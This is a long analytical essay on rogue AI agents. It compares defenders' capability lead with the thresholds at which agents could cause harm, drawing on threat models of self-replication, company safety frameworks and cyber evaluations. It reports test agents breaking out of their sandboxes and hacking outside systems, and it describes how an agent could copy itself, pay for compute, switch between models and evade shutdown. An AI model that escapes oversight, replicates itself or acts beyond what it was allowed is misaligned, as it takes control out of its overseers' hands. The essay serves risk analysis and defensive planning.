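# Rogue AI agents: a defender's capability lead and the thresholds for serious harm

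## Rogue AI agents and why defenders are expected to be stronger

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that keeps acting without the permission or control of any developer, owner or operator. Until recently, such agents appeared only in thought experiments and safety tests. In 2026, agents under test at AI companies and at a British government institute acted against outside computer systems without anyone's approval. What a truly uncontrolled agent could do then became a practical question for the people who run networks and the governments that regulate them. A common, reassuring answer is that whoever has to deal with a rogue agent will have better AI than the agent does. Judging that answer is easier with some knowledge of what an agent is made of, how one could escape control, and which models it could run on afterwards.

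### What an agent needs in order to run

An AI agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Scientific American describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness, connects the model to its tools. It gives the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, such as running a command or opening a web page, returns the result to the model, and repeats. Agents use this same loop whether they are booking flights or breaking into servers.

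The model itself is mostly a very large file of numbers, its weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training. Inference means using the finished weights to produce output. Copying weights is cheap and inference is not, and a good deal follows from that. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file comes to about a terabyte and fits on a drive that anyone can buy in a shop. To run at a useful speed, though, the whole file has to sit in the fast memory of specialised AI chips, and since each chip holds only a fraction of a terabyte, a single running copy needs a server with several of them. (One such server can handle many tasks side by side, so the cost per agent falls if a group of agents shares it.)

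An agent needs more than its weights to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only when the agent has put its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software the code depends on) onto another machine. Somebody also has to pay for that machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls AI systems "self-sovereign" if they can sustain and extend their own operation economically with no human involved. The agent also needs a network connection to earn money and reach new hardware.

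Each of these needs gives someone a way to cut the agent off. A cloud company can shut down its machine, a bank can freeze its payments, and a network operator can block its traffic. How many of these options defenders have depends on how the agent escaped and what it is running on.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping, infiltrating

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue" for several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

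Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone's computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year. Sourbut still calls the problem largely manageable, because much of cyberdefence consists of finding flaws at least as early as attackers do and repairing them. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which a developer has placed the agent. AI agents had done both by October 2026, and in the best-known case they did both together. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models under test had broken out of their testing environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test (Chan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*).

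An agent has fully escaped once it runs on machines that its developer does not control, so the developer can no longer stop it by switching off its own servers. In October 2026, Sourbut classed full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps close. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' actions reached another company's systems, which is different from the models themselves running there.

In insider infiltration, an agent abuses the access it has at the organisation that put it to work. Sourbut called this hypothetical too, but the evidence that it could happen is fairly strong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, investigated this with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operate on their own without any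 human knowing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies could plausibly have set up a minimal rogue deployment, and plausibly had a reason to. They might not have been able to keep it going once the company started looking.

An agent is rogue if nobody can stop it, whether it has some strange goal of its own or is still trying to finish a task that a person gave it. Test agents that their operators can still switch off have not gone rogue in the full sense, though they have misbehaved, sometimes badly. Some people object to the word "rogue" because of what it implies about motive. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that agents in an Anthropic incident "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that in the OpenAI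 case, testers rewarded success, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the model, and that none of this amounts to an AI choosing to escape. These objections seem right about motive, or at least hard to refute, but they don't address whether anyone can control the agent.

Full escape remains hypothetical, probably more because models lack the ability than because they lack reasons to escape. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed experiments in which models tried to copy out their own weights, and suggested that the main barriers may be models' capabilities rather than their motivations. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed steps that models could not reliably complete, including the identity checks that cloud companies require before giving new customers access to machines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeated in June that agents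 could not yet replicate entirely on their own with public techniques, though it relied on work from 2025. Such judgements quickly become outdated. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had already reported models breaking into machines and copying themselves onto them in a controlled experiment, and the summer's incidents involved long chains of action across systems that nobody had prepared for the purpose.

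### Which model a rogue agent could run on

A rogue agent needs a model to run on, and it could get access to one in three ways. It could use stolen weights from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. Or it could send requests to a commercial AI service through a customer account, without having any weights itself.

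The strongest rogue agent would be one running on stolen frontier weights. At the time of the theft, it would be about as capable, copy for copy, as anything its opponents had. It would then start to fall behind, because the developer would keep training new models and the agent most likely couldn't. Training a frontier model takes vastly more computing power than running one. This is also the hardest route for an agent, because developers guard these weights. But nobody can recall a copy once it is out, so defenders would have to find the hardware it runs on. The agent also wouldn't have to steal the weights itself, because a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service could let them out first.

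A rogue agent can run on an open-weight model without stealing anything, because the weights are already public, and anyone who downloads them can train away the safeguards. The best open-weight models have generally been weaker than frontier models, and the size of that gap matters a great deal. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as rivalling its American competitors, and puts any American lead at a few months. As with stolen weights, no developer can switch the model off. The weak point is again the hardware, and it is a serious one for a large model. Hosting a model of Kimi K3's size takes expensive machines and some skill, and an agent that pays for its own servers can't spread the cost across a large customer base.

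If a rogue agent uses a model through an account with a commercial service, the provider does the inference, and the agent needs only a cheap machine to run its scaffold and store its files. It can be as strong as the best model on sale, which may be stronger than anything it could host. To spread, it copies only a small bundle of instructions, memory and access credentials, which can be moved in seconds. But it depends on the provider, which can see every request, refuse dangerous ones and close the account. A provider that recognises the pattern in one account can also look for it in others. Closing the account works something like an off switch, but the provider must first notice a reason to close it.

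An agent can also combine these routes. Its goals and memory can sit in files outside the model, so its scaffold can switch from a commercial service to a downloaded model. Closing the agent's accounts would then make it weaker or slower, but might not end it.

### The replication threat model

Researchers had worked out much of this before agents could do any of it. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) described "autonomous replication and adaptation", which requires an AI system to be able to make money by itself, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more computing power. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes two further components of autonomous replication: installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting when circumstances or security measures change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew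 up their own versions, called "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists these alongside METR's model and identifies resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement as the main abilities involved.

METR's 2023 definition does not require that the system be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. The reasoning was that weights might leak or be stolen anyway, and a useful threshold should still bound the risk after that. The test is therefore whether a model outside its developer's control could support itself and multiply, however it got there. For open-weight models, the question of escape hardly arises, because their weights are already public.

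In November 2024 METR developed the idea further in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. (A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about.) METR's scenario starts with a capable model that is no longer under its developer's control. Copies of the model earn money, partly through fraud and other crime, and spend it on hardware to run more copies, which repeat the process. If each copy earns more than it costs and nothing else limits growth, the population grows until it runs short of victims, customers or chips. By the time the authorities notice, the agents have spread across hidden clusters of computers, and METR concluded that shutting all of these down would be impractical.

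That conclusion is about what authorities could do against a population that is already large and well hidden. It doesn't make the earlier steps likely, and each of them can fail. For example, a population that loses money on every copy won't grow large enough to need hiding.

METR gave the threat lower priority than this conclusion might suggest, and was putting its main effort elsewhere when it published the analysis. Its later work suggests one reason. The 2026 assessment of rogue deployments is about agents inside AI companies, where they would start with access to strong models and plenty of chips. An agent on the open internet would have to acquire both. The inside of a frontier company is therefore the more obvious place to look for a catastrophe caused by the most capable systems. The 2024 threat model is still the relevant one for a population of moderately capable agents that live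 off crime and are hard to get rid of, and cheaper AI models make it more relevant.

### Why defenders should be ahead

If such a population got started, it would face AI companies, governments, cloud providers and security firms. All of them would have their own AI, and there are good reasons to expect it to be better than the rogue agents.

Defenders can download any model that a rogue agent can download and buy any service that it can buy, so if the agent gets its model in either of these ways, the defenders' best model is at least as good. It will usually be better, because developers also have models they have not released. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and more capable than the OpenAI model involved alongside it. The defenders' capability lead is the gap, at a given moment, between the best models defenders have and the models rogue agents run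 on. The lead could fall to zero only if an agent ran on stolen frontier weights or was already inside a frontier company. In the case of stolen weights, the lead would return as soon as the developer finished its next model.

Defenders will probably also have more computing power. *Signals in the Noise* points out that an AI agent, unlike a human adversary, becomes more capable as it gets more resources. This favours whoever has the most chips, although it is usually a reason to fear agents, and most of the chips that can run large models are in data centres whose owners are known. If both sides use the same model, the side with more chips can run more copies and let each work longer on a problem. Rogue agents would have to rent chips under false names, buy them or hijack them, all of which leave traces. Governments could also tighten supply over time, for instance by tracking shipments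 of high-end chips.

Defenders also have the advantage of working in the open. They can repair software before anyone attacks it, ask a cloud company for its records, and get a court to order a seizure.

People at the frontier companies have based policy on this expectation. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and lists protection against rogue agents "in real time" among their uses. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Schneier on Security reaches a similar view from a more pessimistic premise. It argues that defenders need the best AI because no international agreement to control AI is in sight, and that the American government should make clear that it won't ban models for being good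 at hacking.

Both arguments assume that better AI for defenders leads to better protection. Sometimes it does, as when a stronger model finds a flaw and someone repairs it before a weaker model finds it. But a rogue agent doesn't have to beat the best model in the world to steal enough to pay for next month's server, or to break into a hospital whose software nobody has updated. The capability lead belongs to a handful of companies and governments, and the hospital may have none of it. Defenders will probably be stronger than any rogue agents they meet, but that may not be enough to prevent serious harm.

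## Being weaker than defenders and being harmless are different claims

Better AI can make defenders stronger than a rogue agent while leaving the agent able to do a particular harm. Whether the agent is too weak to do that harm depends on what the harm requires, and the defenders' abilities may have little effect on this.

### The weakness claim and the harmlessness claim

Let R(t) be the capability of the best model that rogue agents run on at time t, and let D(t) be the capability of the defenders' best models then. Let T be the danger threshold for a stated harm, which is the level of capability at which an agent can cause that harm under stated conditions. The weakness claim is R(t) < D(t), and the harmlessness claim is R(t) < T.

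T is defined only for a specific harm. Tricking one person out of a few hundred dollars takes much less ability than shutting down a power grid, so an agent can be dangerous in the first respect and harmless in the second. Each combination of the two claims has an everyday example.

| | Too weak to do the harm (R < T) | Able to do the harm (R ≥ T) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the defenders (R < D) | A beginner plays a chess engine and hopes to win | An arsonist with a box of matches lives in a town with an excellent fire brigade |
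| At least as strong as the defenders (R ≥ D) | An expert safecracker faces one sleepy watchman, but nobody can open the vault until its time lock releases | Four armed robbers walk into a shop with one unarmed assistant |

An agent that is weaker than its defenders can still cause harm if the harm requires little capability. An arsonist knows less about fire than the fire brigade and has less equipment, but needs only a match to burn down a dry house. An agent that is stronger than its defenders can also be harmless if the harm requires more capability than it has. A safecracker may be far more skilled than the watchman and still be unable to open the safe.

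Chess is different because the beginner can only succeed by beating the engine. The threshold for success is the engine's own strength, so a weaker beginner will lose. If all harms worked like this, a capability lead would be enough protection.

### What a constant lag does

Suppose that defenders have frontier models and that rogue agents reach every level of capability exactly L months after the frontier does. Then

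R(t) = D(t − L).

If a threshold T stays fixed as defenders' AI improves, and the frontier reaches it at time t*, then D(t*) = T. Rogue capability reaches the same level L months later, since R(t* + L) = D(t*) = T. Rogue agents therefore cross every fixed threshold that the frontier crosses, with a delay of L months.

This result holds for any threshold and any rate of AI improvement, as long as the lag stays constant and the frontier doesn't move backwards. If the frontier keeps advancing, rogue agents will become capable of serious harm on a predictable date, even though they will always be weaker than defenders.

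Researchers often measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Suppose, for example, that this length doubles every 4.7 months and that rogue agents are 6 months behind the defenders' models. The defenders' models can then complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the rogue agents can (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4).

| Month | Defenders' best models | Rogue agents' models |
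|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 | 48 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 | 117 hours | 48 hours |

If a harm requires the ability to complete 20-hour tasks, rogue agents can cause it from month 6. By then defenders can complete 48-hour tasks, and their lead has grown from about 12 hours to 28. The lead reaches about 69 hours by month 12, but it doesn't help the victim of an attack that required only an agent capable of 20-hour tasks.

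The ratio between the two sides can also mislead, because faster progress increases it without making the lead last longer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites a slower doubling time of about seven months, which METR estimated for AI agents' tasks in general. At that pace, the same six-month lag gives defenders a lead of only 1.8 times, but rogue agents still reach each level of capability six months after defenders do.

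A growing lag would keep rogue agents below T for longer. Once the frontier has crossed T, they stay below it only while the lag is longer than the time since the crossing, so a lag that grows from six months to nine and stays there delays them by three more months. To keep them below T permanently, the lag would have to grow by a year every year, which means their models would have to stop improving. That could happen if nobody published or leaked better weights and commercial services reliably shut rogue agents out. Developers could also stop the frontier before it reached T.

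### When the threshold rises too

Delay is still worth having, because people can use the time. A town that knows about its arsonist can fit sprinklers and replace wooden walls with brick. A threshold is a moving threshold if it rises as defenders put better AI to use, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. T then becomes T(t), and rogue agents never catch it if

D(t − L) < T(t) at every time t.

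Defenders must make targets hard enough to withstand each new level of ability within L months of its appearance at the frontier. A lead of L months gives them time to do this but doesn't guarantee that they will.

In the worked example, rogue agents are always at about 41% of the defenders' level, so they never reach a threshold that stays at a fixed, higher percentage of that level. This requirement is fairly modest in one way, since the targets don't have to withstand the best AI in the world. But the threshold must rise as fast as the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps advancing.

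Suppose the threshold starts at four times the rogue agents' capability and rises half as fast, doubling every 9.4 months. The agents would reach a threshold fixed at that starting level after two doublings, or 9.4 months. Hardening doubles that delay to 18.8 months, but the agents still reach the threshold.

Thresholds also rise unevenly across targets. If AI finds a flaw and a software company publishes a patch, a bank might install it the same day and a hospital a year later. The threshold for that bank rises at once. The threshold for breaking into at least one hospital depends on the hospital slowest to install patches, so it may not rise at all when the average hospital improves.

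Anthropic has treated some thresholds as more movable than others. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards, Anthropic (2023) allowed a model to be moved to a lower safety level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) treated the two separately. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It set no formal threshold for cyberattacks but planned to keep assessing the risk, partly because defenders might use similar capabilities.

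### Contests and damage

The threshold for serious harm rises with the defenders' strength mainly when the agent has to beat them. When two sides want something that only one can have, such as control of a market or a territory, the stronger side usually wins. The threshold is then close to the defenders' own strength, so showing that an agent is weaker than the defenders comes close to showing that it is harmless. But an agent can do damage without beating the defenders if it finds a target in poor enough condition. Strong defenders can still repair the target beforehand or catch the culprit afterwards.

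To seize control of a country, an agent would have to keep people and machines obeying it while governments with better AI tried to stop it. It would have to keep this up indefinitely, since the defenders could keep trying. A capability lead therefore helps the defenders a great deal, as long as they use it. They might not, if the strongest models belonged to companies and governments that didn't trust each other. An agent already working inside a government or an AI company could also do a lot before anybody realised it was trying to seize power. And an agent with no hope of winning can still do serious damage in the attempt.

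A ransom demand is a mixture. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and locks its files. Whether it gets in depends on the state of the hospital's software, and whether the hospital pays depends mostly on whether it has good backups and how long it can work without its records. Collecting the money is more like a contest, because the agent has to get it past investigators and currency exchanges that are looking for it with better AI. Defenders could win that part every time, so that the agent never earned anything, and the hospital would still have cancelled its operations. (Unprofitable attacks should become rarer, at least among agents that attack for money, so winning this part does protect later victims.)

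### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known account of an absolute threshold of destructive ability is older than today's AI agents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. They turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and a piece of glass are enough. Governments there cannot keep the secret for long or remove the materials from the world, and many cities are destroyed even though the governments are much stronger than any of the bomb-makers.

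Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, countries have only a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

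Most of the harm that rogue agents might do falls far short of destroying civilisation, but Bostrom's account of how ease and destructiveness trade off still applies. If five moderately skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. The work is equally difficult in both cases, but the pathogen only has to succeed once. Something that does only moderate harm each time can also be devastating if it is so easy that it happens repeatedly.

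#### A pathogen and a million frauds

An engineered pathogen is the hardest case for anyone who relies on a capability lead, because one success may be enough and better AI can't undo its release. Defenders can raise the threshold by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and making vaccines faster. But these measures depend on factories, laboratories and government action, which move more slowly than AI. The US government, for example, had still not finished an update to its DNA screening framework that was due in August 2025, according to a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It is therefore safer to assume that this threshold won't rise during a lead of a few months.

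For now the threshold is high for a different reason. Making a pathogen takes physical work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had nearly five times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing several stages of the actual work. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project took experts, specially trained models and a great deal of laboratory work.

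CSIS concludes from this that it is hard to argue that rogue agents will soon be able to make biological weapons. That seems right on the evidence so far, although the models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old. A rogue agent would need more than intelligence because it can't physically do laboratory work, but it could try to hire or deceive people who have a laboratory. Protection therefore depends on people and suppliers continuing to refuse.

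The threshold for a small fraud is very low, because it needs only one person to believe a message. Suppose agents attempt a million such frauds a day, one in a thousand succeeds, and the average loss is $300. The victims lose $300,000 a day. If defenders then stop nine out of ten of the successful frauds, the losses fall to $30,000, but they return to $300,000 if the agents have the resources to make ten times as many attempts. Better defences reduce the losses, because each success takes more attempts, but they don't end them.

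Bostrom expects easy forms of destruction to happen often because, in a large population, a few people will want to commit almost any given act. That reasoning needs some adjustment for rogue agents, because copies of one agent are likely to have much the same aims. If one copy commits fraud, most of the others probably will too. For the same reason, a million copies of an agent with no interest in fraud might not commit any.

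#### Is the threshold getting closer?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the danger is growing. His 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses warnings that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking. Hanson replies that he has yet to see a data series showing this for any of these harms. He later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg reckoned that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy.

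This is a good objection to the claim that destruction is coming within reach of ever smaller groups, but not to the claim that thresholds exist. Some trend data now exists for AI agents. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. This only partly answers Hanson, because it measures ability in tests and he asked about harm in the world. Sandberg's point about support teams is less reassuring for AI, because an agent with enough computing power can run a team of its own copies. Cost is also less of a barrier. One reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves don't pay what it cost to build a weapon, and people who download a model don't pay for its training either.

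The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that technologies build on one another, so researchers can map them in advance and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. He is objecting to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn, any one of which might be disastrous. A capability lag makes this mapping somewhat easier for AI. If rogue agents trail the frontier by L months, good tests of frontier models show what rogue agents will be able to do L months later.

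### Why one number isn't enough

So far R, D and T have each been a single number, which is a simplification. CSIS describes a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point beyond which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, materials and expertise. AI supplies some of what the actor lacks. The same model might make a harm feasible for a state laboratory but leave a novice far short of it. A rogue agent would have an unusual mix of resources, with plenty of coding skill but no legal identity.

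An agent's abilities can also be very uneven. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested three open-weight models, and no single ranking of them fits the results from runs in which the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Took full control of the machine | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% of runs | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

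Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the best of the three at breaking in, but Qwen3.6-27B was better at finishing the job. A harm that takes several steps requires every one of the abilities involved, so an agent's weakest relevant ability can hold it back even if its average is high. (The machines in this experiment were deliberately easy targets without defences, so the percentages can't be carried over to real networks.)

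A capability lead can also be less useful if it is uneven across skills. Defenders may be far ahead in mathematics and software design, while both sides can already write a convincing email. Being able to write even better emails doesn't help defenders protect the people who receive them.

A threshold is also more like a range than a single point, because whether an agent is above it depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose an agent succeeds at some attack in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. The number of attempts depends on how many copies of the agent are running and whether the defenders notice the early failures. If the defenders fix the weakness after the first attempt, the agent's chance stays at 10%.

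Often nobody knows how many copies of a rogue agent it would take to cause a given harm. Bostrom considers a similar problem with people who want to destroy civilisation. He thinks halving their number might reduce the risk from very easy forms of destruction by only 5% or 10%, because the number needed is so uncertain. If that number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, a halving covers only about a twentieth of the range. Similarly, shutting down half of a rogue agent's copies might not make much difference to whether enough are left to do a particular harm.

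Even a developer with full access to its own model can find it hard to tell which side of a threshold the model is on. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold at the time.

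These thresholds concern AI research rather than rogue agents, but the difficulty is general. If defenders have a six-month lead and take four months to realise that frontier AI has crossed a danger threshold, they have two months left to prepare.

### Replication thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have written absolute thresholds into their safety frameworks, and for a time the ability to replicate was one of them. Anthropic designed its 2023 policy to prevent catastrophes, which it defined roughly as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. A model needed stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

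Anthropic proposed to test for replication with a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The examples ranged from spreading across almost undefended machines on a closed network to adding a feature to web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, since Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of computing. A model reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic made the threshold deliberately cautious so that it would give a warning before a model could replicate in the real world.

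Nobody tried to stop the model during these tests, and Anthropic noted that this made the ability they measured much less dangerous. It guessed that the next level, ASL-4, might include models that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, though a focused human effort could still stop them. Models that could survive concerted human resistance in the long term might belong to a higher level still. The laboratory tests set a fixed threshold, but the higher levels depend increasingly on whether a model can withstand people trying to shut it down.

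In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was unsettled by the change and complained that Anthropic had not explained it, though the changelog does give a short explanation. Anthropic wrote that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the levels first considered called for ASL-3. The changelog does not include the analysis that changed Anthropic's mind.

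By May 2025, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, and Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four capability thresholds, none of which is for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one automated research, and one misaligned AI systems (systems that don't behave as intended) in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to rogue agents. Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mostly to AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could sabotage the development or testing of later models.

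OpenAI has made a similar change. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from the risks it tracks to a category for further research, so replication no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, kept self-replication as one of five main areas of risk in the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and added a test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

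These changes do not imply that replicating agents are harmless. Anthropic said in 2024 only that replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. A population of agents living off fraud could do a lot of damage while falling far short of hundreds of billions of dollars, and frameworks aimed at catastrophes are not designed to prevent that.

A single company's framework also can't cover other developers' models. When a company's model crosses a threshold, the company can add safeguards to it, but those safeguards don't carry over to an open-weight model that reaches the same level L months later. Anthropic gave a related reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. It also committed to delaying development and deployment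 if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.

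## How long the frontier stays ahead and how fast its abilities become cheap

The protection that a capability lead gives depends on how long rogue agents take to catch up with a given ability, and so far that lag has been an assumption. It consists of two delays. The open-weight lag is the time it takes for a model that anyone can download to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The hardware lag is the further time until an agent could get the same ability from a model that runs on a cheap rented machine or a hijacked home computer, since the first downloadable model may need an expensive server. Researchers measured the open-weight lag several times in 2026, but the evidence on the hardware lag is older and more limited.

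### Why abilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how AI abilities spread. A developer spends i dollars on computing power to train a model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the training algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance p is therefore a function of investment:

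p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training one standard image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

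These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

Their example has three actors: a large investor that pushes the frontier forward, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train a model that good. Three rounds of improvements then make it affordable, first to the large investor, next to the company, and finally to the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor's models are far beyond it.

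A cheaper training method lets an individual build a model as good as the former best in the world, but a large investor can use the same method to build a better one. The investor can therefore stay ahead for as long as it outspends everyone else and better performance is still worth having.

Some arithmetic shows how the delay depends on budgets. If the two rates above held together, a dollar of training would go twice as far every 6.5 months. An actor with half the leader's budget would reach each level 6.5 months after the leader. An actor with a thousandth of the budget, which is about ten halvings, would get there around 65 months after the leader. Neither delay would change unless the ratio between the budgets did. (The nine-month figure comes from image recognition, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate for language models.)

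### Bigger budgets, ceilings and released weights

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's budget stays the same, then drop the assumption because leaders' budgets have grown enormously. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Leaders also keep their best algorithms secret. Growing budgets and secrecy both lengthen the delay before others gain the same abilities. In the paper's illustration, a leader that doubles its budget every two years adds 6.5 months to the delay over those two years if the follower's budget stays fixed. But the delay would have to grow by 24 months in that time to stop the follower from gaining new abilities.

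A performance ceiling narrows a leader's advantage, because a leader close to the ceiling gains little from further improvements while everyone else continues to catch up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Some harmful abilities may have ceilings too, since there is presumably a limit to how convincing a fraudulent email can be. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders near a ceiling would still have more chips and could run more copies of their models for defence.

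Releasing weights makes the biggest difference to how soon others catch up. In the three-actor example, everyone has to train their own model. If a well-funded company publishes its weights, the individual can download the model that its whole training budget produced, and nobody can undo the release. Instead of waiting five years, someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget only has to wait until the best-funded company that publishes its weights reaches the same level.

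Distillation shortens the wait further. A developer distils a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Other developers can therefore benefit from some of the leader's investment even if they never obtain its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists distillation among the reasons why small open models have kept up so well, along with better consumer chips and the fast growth of open-weight developers' own training runs.

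### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

The most detailed public measurement of the frontier's lead in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models to find which closed model each one matches.

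The first test used 70 narrow tasks that each required a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI rated 18 suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

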